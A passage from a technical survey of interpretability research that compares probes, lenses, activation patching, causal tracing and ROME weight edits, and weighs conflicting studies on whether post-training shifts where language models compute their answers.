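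When a model writes out its reasoning, a probe's prediction can also reflect the next word rather than the final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) examined Qwen3.5-4B on puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, one probe predicted that candidate with 96.6% accuracy, against 23.4% by chance. A probe of the same design, trained to predict the eventual answer from the same internal states, reached 22.1%, close to its chance level of 18.6%. The eventual answer became readable mainly when the model was about to write it. Accuracy rose from 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion to 85.7% one token before it.

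This doesn't hold for all written reasoning. When Qwen3-8B worked on general-knowledge questions, Han and colleagues could read the final answer more strongly than the next candidate. The model, task and probe all differed from those in the first experiment, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.

In Gemma-3-4B-it, answers are often readable before the reasoning starts. Zahedi and colleagues told the model to think step by step, then checked whether the correct final answer was a top word in the J-lens readout at any position in the question. The correct answer appeared for 92% of single-fact questions and 43% of multi-hop ones, while a plausible wrong answer appeared at most 5% of the time. For puzzles about ordering objects, the correct answer appeared only 5% of the time, no more often than a wrong one. They didn't edit these early answers, so it is unclear whether the model relies on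 them or works out the answer again as it writes.

### Rewriting a fact in the weights

All of these interventions alter hidden states during a single run. To test whether a layer stores a fact, Meng and colleagues altered its weights. Their method, ROME, treats the second matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a lookup table in which the incoming neuron activations are a key and the output is a value. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it first finds the key $k_*$ for the Space Needle by averaging the activations at the last token of the name over several contexts. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" while keeping its general description of the subject the same. Finally, it changes the matrix:

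$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

$C$ records how keys vary and correlate in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, so the new fact is stored. The outputs for other keys change in proportion to their similarity to $k_*$. If $C$ is the identity matrix and $k_*$ is (1, 0), the output for (0, 1) stays the same, while the output for (0.2, 0.98) shifts by 20% of the change for $k_*$. The edit has rank one because the correction is a single column multiplied by a single row.

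On 7,500 CounterFact records, ROME made GPT-2 XL prefer the new answer in essentially every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the question was paraphrased. The model still preferred the correct answer for 75.4% of similar subjects, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits carried over to paraphrases best when made at the last subject token, around layer 18, close to the site causal tracing had found. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the MLPs there store the facts.

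That comparison averaged over many facts. Hase and colleagues tested whether the agreement holds for individual facts, using 652 that GPT-J knows. For each fact, they compared the success of an edit at a layer with the share of the answer's probability that causal tracing recovered there. If edits work best where a fact is stored, the two should rise together. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, while the tracing result explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%.

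The 94.7% figure is less informative than it seems. ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so nearly all of the variation must come from its failure there. Success on paraphrased questions is a more informative measure because the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of its variation, but tracing still added just 2.4 percentage points.

Hase and colleagues also tried to make editing more like tracing. They erased facts, strengthened them, restored the answer given under noise, and trained the model to give the correct answer despite the noise. The last method matched tracing best, but even then tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. Results were similar for GPT-2 XL, for another dataset, and for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

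Noisy measurements may account for part of the weak relationship. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, rewording a prompt about the Eiffel Tower moved the traced layer by up to eight layers, and a measure that unstable can't predict much about a single fact. The same instability would also limit how well a trace can locate where that fact is stored.

### How an edit can work at the wrong layer

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the finding by showing that changing a hidden vector along one direction can activate a route to the answer that the model doesn't normally use. In an MLP with two neurons, for example, the first might be 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum but have no effect on the output. Activating the second would move the answer toward Paris, but it is 0 for both prompts. Patching the Eiffel Tower's component along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$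 into the Colosseum prompt changes that prompt's activations from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The answer then moves toward Paris because of a neuron that neither prompt activates on its own.

Makelov and colleagues show that patches of this kind are approximately equivalent to rank-one weight edits. ROME could therefore succeed at a layer that never stored the original fact. They consider the problem less likely for patches to the residual stream, where Zahedi and colleagues made their edits.

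The same weakness affects edits to attention heads. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B that seemed to encode truthfulness. A simple edit made the model more truthful when applied to these heads than when applied to random ones. But when they trained the best edit they could find for each set, the random heads often did as well. For five of 24 randomly chosen heads, editing that head alone matched the effect of training the attention output matrices in every layer.

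Newer work on factual edits supports choosing the layer by direct testing. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) found that editing one fixed layer per model usually works nearly as well as editing the best layer for each fact. On the WikiBio benchmark, GPT-2 XL's edit accuracy was 0.826 with a fixed layer, 0.890 with the best layer for each fact, and 0.689 when causal tracing guided the choice. A layer that is good for editing many facts may simply be a convenient place to add information.

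Causal tracing is more useful for finding the right token to edit than the right layer. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. All four had the familiar site in early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token. In the two masked models, that token was also the best one to edit, but the best layers to edit only partly overlapped with the traced ones.

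Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing shows where hidden states carry information about a fact during a run, which is a different question from where to change the weights. If fine-tuning moves the peak of a trace to a later layer, the states that can restore the answer have changed, but the fact may still be stored in the same weights.

| Method | What success at a layer supports | What success does not establish | What failure does not establish |
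|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A classifier can recover the answer from this hidden state | The model has computed the answer or uses it | The information is absent |
| Lens | The lens decodes this state as the answer | This copy of the word affects the output | The model lacks the answer at this layer |
| Patch | This state carries enough information to change or restore the answer | The state contains the finished answer, or this layer's weights store it | The information is irrelevant, since another token or route may carry it |
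| Weight edit | Changing this layer can change the model's answer | This layer stored the original fact | This layer plays no part in recalling the fact |

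## Causal tracing before and after fine-tuning

To find out whether training changed where a model retrieves an answer, researchers have to run the same interventions on a base model and on the model trained from it. Three studies have done this, and their conclusions conflict. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) concludes that post-training leaves the storage locations of facts unchanged. *L2-LoRA* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) concludes that fine-tuning moves a model's knowledge of a task to higher layers. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) concludes that in instruction-tuned models, which are post-trained to follow users' requests, the layer that supplies grammatical information to the answer comes about ten layers after the layer where a probe finds that information.

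### Nearly identical maps for true and false statements

Du and colleagues asked models to judge statements as true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that had a different subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". The prompt gave four judged examples, then the statement, then the words "This statement is:". They saved the hidden states from the run on the true statement and swapped them, one at a time, into the run on the false one. For token $i$ and layer $\ell$, they recorded

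$$M_i^{\ell} = \log\frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

after the swap. A high value means that this one state made the model accept the false statement. The measure is the same as the difference between the two words' logits, which is the kind of measure that Zhang and Nanda recommend. Du and colleagues averaged it over pairs with the same token pattern, such as a three-token city and a one-token country, so that each cell of the resulting map refers to the same part of the sentence.

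Causal tracing showed strong effects at the subject, the object and the last token in Llama-3.1-8B, in its Instruct version and in a version that had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

| Statements | Pairs | Correlation, base and Instruct | Largest difference | Correlation, base and SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 238 | 0.992 | 0.4 | 0.996 |
| The same, negated | 215 | 0.985 | 0.4 | 0.995 |
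| One number is larger than another | 406 | 0.997 | 0.3 | 0.998 |
| One number is smaller than another | 487 | 0.981 | 0.5 | 0.986 |
| Meanings of Spanish words | 25 | 0.995 | 0.3 | 0.998 |
| The same, negated | 33 | 0.982 | 0.5 | 0.979 |
| Facts taken from the SFT data | 55 | 0.998 | 0.2 | 0.997 |

The last row counters the objection that the maps stayed the same because fine-tuning never touched these facts. The rows on numbers show that the stability isn't limited to facts a model has to look up, since it can work out by a rule whether seventy-eight is larger than seventy-three.

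Mistral-7B gave similar results, with correlations above 0.96 in every case except negated Spanish translations, where the maps of the base model and the SFT model had a correlation of −0.08. Even before any swap, that SFT model gave "TRUE" an average probability of about 78% on false statements, so almost any swap seemed to work. A model's map can therefore change completely because the model has become bad at the task.

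### How far a location could move unnoticed

Before computing these correlations, Du and colleagues simplified the maps by dividing the range of averages into 20 equal bins, setting the lower ten to 0 and the upper ten to 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Suppose the averages run from −4, where a swap does nothing, to 4. A swap that raises the log ratio from −4 to −0.1 makes "TRUE" about 50 times as likely relative to "FALSE", but it falls in the lower half and counts as 0. If fine-tuning strengthened or moved many such effects, the simplified maps would not show it.

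The correlations are also high partly because a few tokens matter in both models and most tokens matter in neither. An imaginary map with 32 layers and 15 tokens illustrates how much movement a high correlation can hide. The subject's effect is 1 up to layer 8, then falls by 0.2 per layer and reaches 0 at layer 13. The last token's effect is 0 up to layer 13, then rises by 0.2 per layer to 1. All other cells are 0. Moving both transitions to later layers changes the map as follows.

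| Shift | Correlation with the original map | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| 2 layers | 0.97 | 0.4 |
| 10 layers | 0.65 | 1.0 |

The Llama results are therefore strong evidence against a ten-layer move of the strongest effects. They are compatible with a move of about one layer, which could produce differences about as large as the largest ones in the real maps, 0.2 to 0.5. A difference of 0.5 is roughly a quarter of the full range, or more if one of the two values came from the lower half. For the city statements in Llama Instruct, the largest difference was 0.4 over all tokens but only 0.2 at the subject and object, so the biggest change was at another token, probably the last one, which was the only other place with strong effects.

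### Swapping states between the two models

Du and colleagues also copied states from one model into the other. States from the base model almost always made the post-trained model label the false statement as true, but states from the post-trained model often failed to do the same in the base model. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts usable and develops new ones that the base model can't use.

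The failures probably don't come from a wholesale change in how the model represents information. Du and colleagues trained probes for truth on the base model's states and applied them to the states of Llama Instruct. On the city statements, the base model's probe was 95.9% accurate, compared with 94.7% for a probe trained on Llama Instruct itself. The representation of refusal did change, however. Removing Llama Instruct's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the direction found in the base model left them at 95%. So post-training can change how a model represents something, and these methods can detect the change.

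The swaps may also have failed because they replaced only one state. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, copied the states of whole groups of tokens between models, using negated city statements from the same collection as Du and colleagues. The base versions of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, two open models with 32 layers, judged these statements badly, even though a probe at the last token separated true from false perfectly. Supervised fine-tuning fixed most or all of the problem. Laubrock then copied states from the fine-tuned OLMo 2 into its base model and measured how much of the improvement transferred.

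| Tokens copied into the OLMo 2 base model | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 14 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The statement | 22% | 82% | 67% | 33% |
| Everything after the statement | 36% | 37% | 52% | 97% |

In OLMo 2, the upper layers of the base model could use the fine-tuned model's layer-12 states for the statement almost as well as the fine-tuned model could. The result was similar when the statement came before the question, so fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represents the negated statement itself. In Apertus, however, the statement's states never transferred more than 23%, while the states after the statement transferred 96% by layer 10. In the 12-billion- and 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models, the highest shares for the statement's states were 45% and 19%. These figures are less reliable, because the base versions put only about a fifth to a quarter of their probability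 on the two answer words.

Laubrock points out that these swaps show at what depth two models differ, but not which layer created the difference. The same caution applies to *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), which reports that copying a fine-tuned model's states into the original model at the third-to-last layer raised the similarity of their outputs from 0.72 to 0.79. Copying at the third layer had almost no effect. A late state accumulates the changes from every earlier layer, so we would expect a late swap to transfer more even if fine-tuning had changed every layer equally.

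### An upward shift after training on one kind of task

Zhang and colleagues used causal tracing to find the layers that hold a model's general knowledge, so that they could reduce how much of it the model loses during fine-tuning. They compared Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, with three models built from it. MetaMath-7B had further training on mathematics problems, CodeLlama-7B on code, and a third model on commonsense questions.

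Standard causal tracing measures the probability of one answer word, but a solution to a mathematics problem can run to many words. Zhang and colleagues therefore added up the effects over the whole correct answer, $y_1$ to $y_T$:

$$\mathrm{IE}(\ell)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[p(y_t\mid x_{\text{noise}},v_{t,\ell})-p(y_t\mid x_{\text{noise}})\Big]$$

Here $x_{\text{noise}}$ is the damaged input and $v_{t,\ell}$ is the clean state that Zhang and colleagues restored. They averaged the result over a dataset and rescaled it to give each layer's percentage of the total. In the base model, the lower layers had the largest percentages. In the descendants, the percentages shifted toward higher layers for mathematics, code and commonsense reasoning. Zhang and colleagues show this shift as curves, not as a number of layers.

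The rescaling makes the curves hard to interpret. Suppose the lower half of the base model has a total effect of 0.12 and the upper half 0.04, so their shares are 75% and 25%. If fine-tuning leaves the lower half at 0.12 and raises the upper half to 0.12, both shares become 50%. The curve shifts toward the upper layers even though the lower layers' effect hasn't changed. The same shift could also occur if the lower layers lost influence and the upper ones gained none. Only the effects before rescaling can distinguish these cases, and only a loss in the lower layers combined with a gain in the upper ones would fit the idea that knowledge has moved.

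The choice of which tokens to damage adds a second difficulty. Meng and colleagues add noise to the subject because it identifies the fact. Zhang and colleagues add it to randomly selected tokens, which might be a number that the answer depends on or a word such as "the". Restoring a token that doesn't matter shows little about how the model solves the problem. If the token does matter, restoring it at the lowest layers undoes the damage, so a large effect there isn't evidence of stored knowledge. Zhang and Nanda disregard the large effects in the first three layers of GPT-2 XL for a related reason, because GPT-2's first MLP strongly affects every task. Random damage affects both models, so it doesn't by itself explain why they differ, but some of the difference could be due to chance unless both receive the same noise at the same tokens.

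Summing over the whole answer also mixes calculation with style. A written solution contains many words that involve no arithmetic, and training on MetaMath's examples makes a model assign higher probability to their usual phrasing. The formula also uses the same index $t$ for the measured word and the restored token. If this means that the restored state is the one from which the model predicts the measured word, restoring it in the last layers must raise that word's probability, whatever the model has learned. A fine-tuned model that assigns the wording higher probability would then show a larger gain in those layers.

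CodeLlama-7B showed the shift for commonsense and mathematical reasoning as well as for code, which suggests that the shift is not about knowledge of a particular task. This result would be odd if learning a task moved that task's own knowledge upward, but it would make sense if further training generally changed how much the upper layers contribute or how the model responds to noise.

Another problem is that the base model was weak at mathematics. Before Zhang and colleagues trained it, it scored only 3.29% on AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems. If a model can't solve a problem, a trace shows which states make it assign more probability to a solution it didn't produce. Comparing that trace with one of MetaMath-7B is a little like comparing the two Mistral models on the task that one of them could no longer do.

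### Training one layer at a time

To support their interpretation, Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a single layer of Llama2-7B on mathematics with LoRA, repeated this for each layer, and tested every resulting model. Training a lower layer improved mathematics little and damaged general knowledge the most, while training a higher layer helped more and did less damage. The changes were only about one or two percentage points.

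They saw larger differences when they trained several layers together, starting from either end of the model.

| Layers trained | AddSub, from the bottom | MMLU, from the bottom | AddSub, from the top | MMLU, from the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.29 | 43.95 | 3.29 | 43.95 |
| 2 | 3.29 | 40.37 | 13.42 | 43.85 |
| 4 | 4.05 | 41.45 | 14.68 | 43.68 |
| 6 | 11.14 | 41.71 | 17.22 | 43.88 |

MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam, used here to measure general knowledge. Training the top layers is clearly better for improving on AddSub while losing little elsewhere. As with ROME, success at a layer doesn't show that the knowledge ends up there when all layers can change. Changing the lowest layers also alters the input to every layer above, which would damage general performance whether or not the lowest layers store facts.

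When Zhang and colleagues trained every layer with ordinary LoRA, the sizes of the weight changes had little relation to the locations that causal tracing had found, and the lower layers changed considerably. They take this as a reason to restrain the lower layers, so their method, L2-LoRA, penalizes changes there more heavily. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it raised accuracy to 65.3%, compared with 60.6% for ordinary LoRA. But this result is poor evidence for the causal tracing map, because the penalties in these experiments came from a fixed curve that declines with depth. Any theory that the lower layers should change little would have led to a similar curve.

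### A later peak in instruction-tuned models

Lu and colleagues studied grammar using sentences like "John told Mary to leave", where Mary is the one who leaves, and "John promised Mary to leave", where John is. A model that always picks the nearest name gets the first sentence right and the second wrong. Their test set has 48 sentences, with eight of each type in each of English, Chinese and German.

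They copied states from one sentence, the donor, into another sentence of the same type and language. At each layer, they replaced three states together, those of the two names and the verb "leave". They then calculated

$$\text{lift}(\ell) = R_{\text{correct}}(\ell) - R_{\text{wrong}}(\ell)$$

where $R$ is the share of answers that the swap rescues, using donors that the model answers correctly or incorrectly. If correct donors rescue 50% and wrong donors rescue 13%, the lift is 0.37. Subtracting the second rate removes rescues that any disturbance would have caused. The main results concern the "promised" sentences, with a direct question about who leaves.

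| Model | Best layer for the probe | Layer of the largest lift | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 7 | 9 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, base | 18 | 18–20 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, instruction-tuned | 16 | 26 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 17 | 27 | About 0.19 |

The "ten layers" in the conclusion is the distance between the probe's best layer and the patching peak within each instruction-tuned model, not the distance between a base model and its descendant. Qwen3-0.6B is the only model that Lu and colleagues patched in both versions, and its peak moved by six to eight layers. Part of the ten-layer gap comes from the probe, whose best layer is two layers earlier in the descendant. That best layer also depends on the sentences used. Lu and colleagues list layer 16 for the "told" sentences but layer 19 for the "promised" ones, and using layer 19 would reduce the gap to seven.

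A bigger concern is that Lu and colleagues tested only layers from the probe's best layer upward. In the Qwen3-0.6B base model, the largest lift begins at the first layer they tried, so the true peak could be earlier. The probe and patching therefore agree in base models partly because of where the search began, and this agreement makes the later peak in instruction-tuned models look so striking.

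The sample is also small. The Qwen3-0.6B base model answers 17 of the 24 "promised" sentences correctly, while the instruction-tuned version answers only 6 correctly. If a rescue means turning a wrong answer into a right one, the base model's curve uses at most 7 sentences and the instruction-tuned model's uses 18. The number of correct donor sentences also falls from 17 to 6. Lu and colleagues point to more than 10,000 patched observations, but these reuse the same few sentences at many layers and can't replace a larger set of sentences.

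Other results cast doubt on whether the late peak is the layer where the model begins to use the information. In Qwen3-14B, layer 27 is the best layer for "promised" sentences, but its lift for "told" sentences is −0.42, meaning that correct donors do much worse than wrong ones. On "told" sentences, Qwen3-0.6B's lift goes from −0.35 at layers 22–24 to +0.35 at layer 26. Lu and colleagues suggest that the models haven't yet settled on an answer in the layers with negative lifts. With so few sentences, large swings between neighboring layers could also be noise. Layer 26 is also surprisingly late because Qwen3-0.6B has only 28 layers, which would leave almost no layers for information about a changed name or verb to reach the end of the prompt.

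The probe is also an unreliable reference point. When Lu and colleagues tested it on sentences with verbs that weren't in its training data, it worked for Qwen3-14B but failed for the "promised" sentences in all the smaller models. In those models, it had mostly learned which verbs go with which answer. Adding the probe's direction to the states of the instruction-tuned Qwen3-0.6B changed no answers.

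Lu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary, which seems right. The matched pair suggests that instruction tuning may have made late states at these three tokens more influential, but it doesn't establish a general shift of ten layers.

### Why the three results differ

The studies differ in nearly every respect that could affect a location.

| | Du and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
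|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Judging facts and number comparisons | Mathematics, code, commonsense | Who performs an action |
| Training | General post-training | Mostly narrow, on one kind of task | General instruction tuning |
| Intervention | Swap between two statements | Noise, then restoration | Swap between two sentences |
| Tokens | Every token, one at a time | Random tokens damaged, effects summed over the answer | Two names and a verb, together |
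| Measure | Logit difference, with weak effects set to 0 | Sum of probabilities, as a percentage per layer | Difference between rescue rates |
| Result | Almost no change | Upward shift | Later peak |

Differences in method could be enough to explain the conflict. Within a single model, Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak when they used noise, but almost none when they swapped subjects. The choice of measure can also change the result. *How to use and interpret activation patching* notes that swaps mostly have additive effects on logits, and that probabilities exaggerate the effects near a threshold. With two possible answers, raising the logit difference from −4 to −2 increases the probability of the right one by 10 percentage points, but raising it from −1 to 1 increases it by 46. Fine-tuning that makes a model more confident can therefore change which layers look important in a probability-based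 trace, even if every swap has the same effect on the logits as before. Whether this accounts for the present conflict is untested, because none of the three studies applied another's measure to its own models.

Changes in what the models can do may also explain why their maps differ, and this explanation has some direct support. The Mistral model that failed at negated translations had an unrecognizable map. Llama2-7B could barely do the mathematics that its descendant had learned, and Qwen3-0.6B usually got the "promised" sentences right before instruction tuning and wrong afterward. Saynova and colleagues found that guesses and heuristics depend on later layers than recall does, so a change of strategy could look like a change of location. Du and colleagues mostly compared models that could both do the task, and found the least movement.

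Fine-tuning may move procedures but leave facts where they are. This would fit later evidence that circuits for skills change more than circuits for knowledge, but it is still conjecture as an explanation of these three studies. The number comparisons in Du and colleagues' study count against a simple version of it, and so does an experiment in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) disabled one layer at a time and tested the model on mathematics problems. Apart from layers at the two ends of the network, disabling layer 15 or 18 did the most damage in Llama-3.1-8B, and disabling layer 23 did the most in Qwen2.5-7B. These layers remained critical in versions with instruction tuning, reinforcement learning, or training on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. Removing one could reduce accuracy on mathematics by 60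 to 80%, whereas removing a layer reduced accuracy on trivia questions by at most 10 to 30%.

This is good evidence that post-training doesn't fundamentally change how these models do mathematics. It can't rule out the smaller changes that Zhang and colleagues may have seen, because a layer can remain indispensable while others gain influence. Removing a layer also disrupts every word of a long solution, so the test doesn't show where the model computes any particular result.

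*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares how an SFT model and its fully post-trained version do addition, and it also finds no clear causal change. Giving one model the other's written reasoning strongly affected its answers, but there was no reliable evidence that the later training had changed how a model responds to reasoning from different sources. Two interventions on hidden states gave no support for the idea that the models handle carrying differently. One targeted directions that seemed to represent the carried digit, and the other targeted short stretches of the residual stream. The authors caution that null results like these don't show that the information is absent.

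The type of training is the least tested explanation. Narrow training on mathematics might change the upper layers more than general post-training does. However, Lu and colleagues report a shift after general instruction tuning, while Du and colleagues find almost none. Model size might also matter, since Lu and colleagues' only matched pair has 0.6 billion parameters and Du and colleagues' models have 7 or 8 billion.

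Differences in the measures and in the models' abilities seem the most likely causes. Any remaining shift also has to be larger than the instability of the method. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, rewording alone moved a fact by eight layers, and the shift in Qwen3-0.6B is no larger than that.

### An experiment that would decide between them

A decisive experiment would apply all three measures to the same models and questions. It would need at least one base model and two kinds of models fine-tuned from it, one with general post-training and one with narrow training on mathematics. Factual and procedural questions should have answers of the same form, such as a single number that is either a date or the result of a sum. All models would receive the same bare prompt in several wordings, and each comparison would include only questions that both the base model and the fine-tuned model answer correctly.

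Within each model, the experimenter would swap states between two intact prompts at every token and every layer, starting from the embeddings. The main result would be the handoff layer for each question, calculated from logit differences without rescaling or setting anything to 0. The experimenter would then subtract the base model's handoff layer from the descendant's to get the shift for that question, and could compare this shift with the variation between wordings. The explanations predict different results.

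| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The measures cause the conflict | The handoff stays put, but percentages based on summed probabilities move upward |
| The models' abilities cause it | The shift disappears among questions that both models answer correctly |
| Only procedures move | The handoff comes later for sums but not for dates |
| Only narrow training moves answers | The handoff comes later in the mathematics model but not in the general one |

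Laubrock's experiment is the closest to this design so far. It uses public statements, several model families, 12 layers and swaps in both directions. It tests which states carry the difference between two models, but not at which layer each individual model passes the information along. Adding swaps within each model would show this.

Swapping states between models would still help interpret a shift. Suppose the handoff moved from layer 14 to layer 17. If the base model's layer 14 states worked when copied into the fine-tuned model at layer 17, the fine-tuned model would probably be doing the same work at a later layer. If those states failed but the fine-tuned model's own layer 17 states worked, fine-tuning would more likely have changed the form of the information as well as the layer where the handoff happens.

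## Layer-by-layer predictions before and after post-training

Causal tracing gives conflicting evidence about whether fine-tuning moves an answer to later layers. A lens can test the narrower question of whether a model settles on its next word at a later layer after post-training. In *The Convergence Gap*, Zhou (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3, Mistral, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V2 families. Compared with the base models, the instruction-tuned versions stayed further from their final predictions until later layers.

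### Two routes to the same prediction

For each layer, Zhou decodes a word distribution $p^{\ell}$ and measures its distance from the model's final distribution $p^{L}$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^{\ell}\,\|\,p^{L}) = \sum_w p^{\ell}(w)\,\ln\frac{p^{\ell}(w)}{p^{L}(w)}$$

This version of the convergence gap weights each word by its probability at layer $\ell$, whereas the earlier three-word example used the final probabilities. The gap is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms.

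Suppose a base model and its post-trained version each have 12 layers, and both assign a probability of 0.9 to "Paris" and 0.1 to "Rome" at the final layer.

| Layer | Base: "Paris" | Base: gap | Descendant: "Paris" | Descendant: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 11 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 12 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

At layer 10, for example, the descendant's gap is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1), or −0.32 + 1.08, which is about 0.75 nats. Over layers 9 to 11, the gap averages 0.17 nats in the base model and 0.52 in the descendant, a difference of 0.35 nats, even though the two models give exactly the same output.

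### What the controls rule out

A more confident model can have a larger gap even if its middle layers haven't changed. If the descendant's final probability for "Paris" were 0.99 instead of 0.90, its gap at layer 11 would rise from 0.31 to 1.18 nats with no change at layer 11. Zhou therefore paired predictions from one model with predictions from the other that had similar final confidence, entropy (how widely the probability is spread over words) and margin between the top two words. In the late layers, the descendants' gap was still larger, by 0.425 nats with the raw logit lens and 0.762 nats with the tuned lens.

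This shows that greater final confidence isn't the whole explanation. But predictions that match on all three measures can still concern different words in different texts, and some may be harder than others. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) used the tuned lens and found that wrong answers tended to have slightly later commitment layers than right ones. The effect was consistent but weak, with 97% of the correlations positive and 80% below 0.3.

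Zhou also ran two checks that don't use the final distribution as a reference. Both models read the same text, so a difference in the text can't explain the results. The descendants' decoded distributions changed more from one layer to the next, by 0.052 in Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the distance between two distributions. The descendants' top word also had 0.203 more changes still to come, about one extra change for every five predictions. But these checks still depend on a lens, and the top word can change merely because two nearly tied words swap places.

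The chat template is another difference between the models. To separate its effect from that of the weights, Zhou had four of the descendants write responses and then replayed the same tokens through the base model, the descendant with its template, and the descendant without it. Zhou repeated the test with text the base models had written. The table gives the descendant's late gap minus the base model's, in nats, using the raw lens.

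| Text replayed | Predictions compared | With template | Without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the descendant | All | +1.181 | +0.549 |
| Written by the descendant | Matched on final confidence | +0.548 | +0.202 |
| Written by the base model | All | +0.610 | +0.429 |
| Written by the base model | Matched on final confidence | +0.025 | +0.012 |

On the descendants' text, a little over half of the unmatched difference comes from the template, which changes the input. The rest can't come from the template or from different continuations, because the tokens are identical. Matching on confidence removes more than half of this remaining difference.

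The last row, which covers text from the base models, is the most important test of how general the effect is. Almost none of the effect remains there after matching. The estimate with the template is imprecise, with a 95% interval from −0.183 to +0.233, and the matching was less even than in the other tests. Without the template, the interval is narrower, from −0.040 to +0.064. These results support the claim that predictions settle later on the kind of text that chat models write, but not that they settle later on all text.

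A different measure also suggests that predictions settle at later layers after post-training. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, measured the cosine similarity between the logits decoded at each layer and the final logits. Post-trained versions of Qwen3-4B generally aligned with their final logits at later layers than the base model did. Doubling every logit would make a model more confident without changing the cosine similarity, so this result is harder to attribute to confidence alone, but it covers only one model family. Wei and colleagues also found that the middle layers of Pythia-12B became less similar to its final output during pretraining, so a late change in the prediction isn't unique to post-training.

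### Family puzzles with two to ten steps

A prediction that appears in a later layer could mean that the model is doing more work. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tests with short stories about families whether models use more layers for harder problems. In a two-step story, Michael has a son named John, and John has a sister named Elizabeth. The model must complete a sentence about Elizabeth's relation to Michael with "daughter". Other stories connect up to ten relations. The answer is always a single token, so the model must work it out in one pass through its layers, without writing intermediate steps.

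Curth and colleagues first applied the raw logit lens to pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters. Words for family relations became readable about two-thirds of the way through every model. In some larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the correct answer began to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they also solved few of the puzzles.

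The patching test changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "uncle", and then restored the original hidden state at one token and one layer. In longer stories, information from the changed word generally moved to other tokens at an earlier layer. It also tended to reach the last token earlier, although that trend disappeared when the stories contained more varied relations.

Earlier work found little sign that models use more layers for harder problems. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reported that layers in the second half contribute much less to the residual stream than those in the first half, and found no evidence that models use them to combine intermediate results. That study averaged over all the tokens in an answer, which Curth and colleagues argue can obscure differences that are visible in their single-token answers.

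They then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, calculating the loss only on the answer word. They used LoRA on the attention layers for one set of models and trained all the weights in the other.

| Result | LoRA on attention | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| Depth at which family words become readable | Similar to the base model | Much earlier, especially in larger models |
| Depth of correct answers under the lens | Similar for short and long chains | Later for long chains |
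| Layers that mix information between tokens | About the same range as before | Many more |
| Accuracy on chains of 11 to 15 relations | Stays high | Falls |
| GPT-2 XL's perplexity on Wikipedia text, 14.2 before training | 14.5 | Above 1,000 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so the last row means that training all the weights destroyed GPT-2 XL's general ability to write. This loss may also explain why family words became readable so early, since the states of a model that only has to produce 14 possible answers no longer have to be suitable for predicting anything else.

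Patching and the lens gave different results for both types of training. In GPT-2 Large with LoRA, answers became readable through the lens at about the same depth as before, but information about the first relation reached the last token substantially later. Training all the weights made family words readable earlier, but the model used more layers to combine information across the story. A lens could therefore miss a delay in the computation, or show an answer earlier even though the model uses more layers to work it out.

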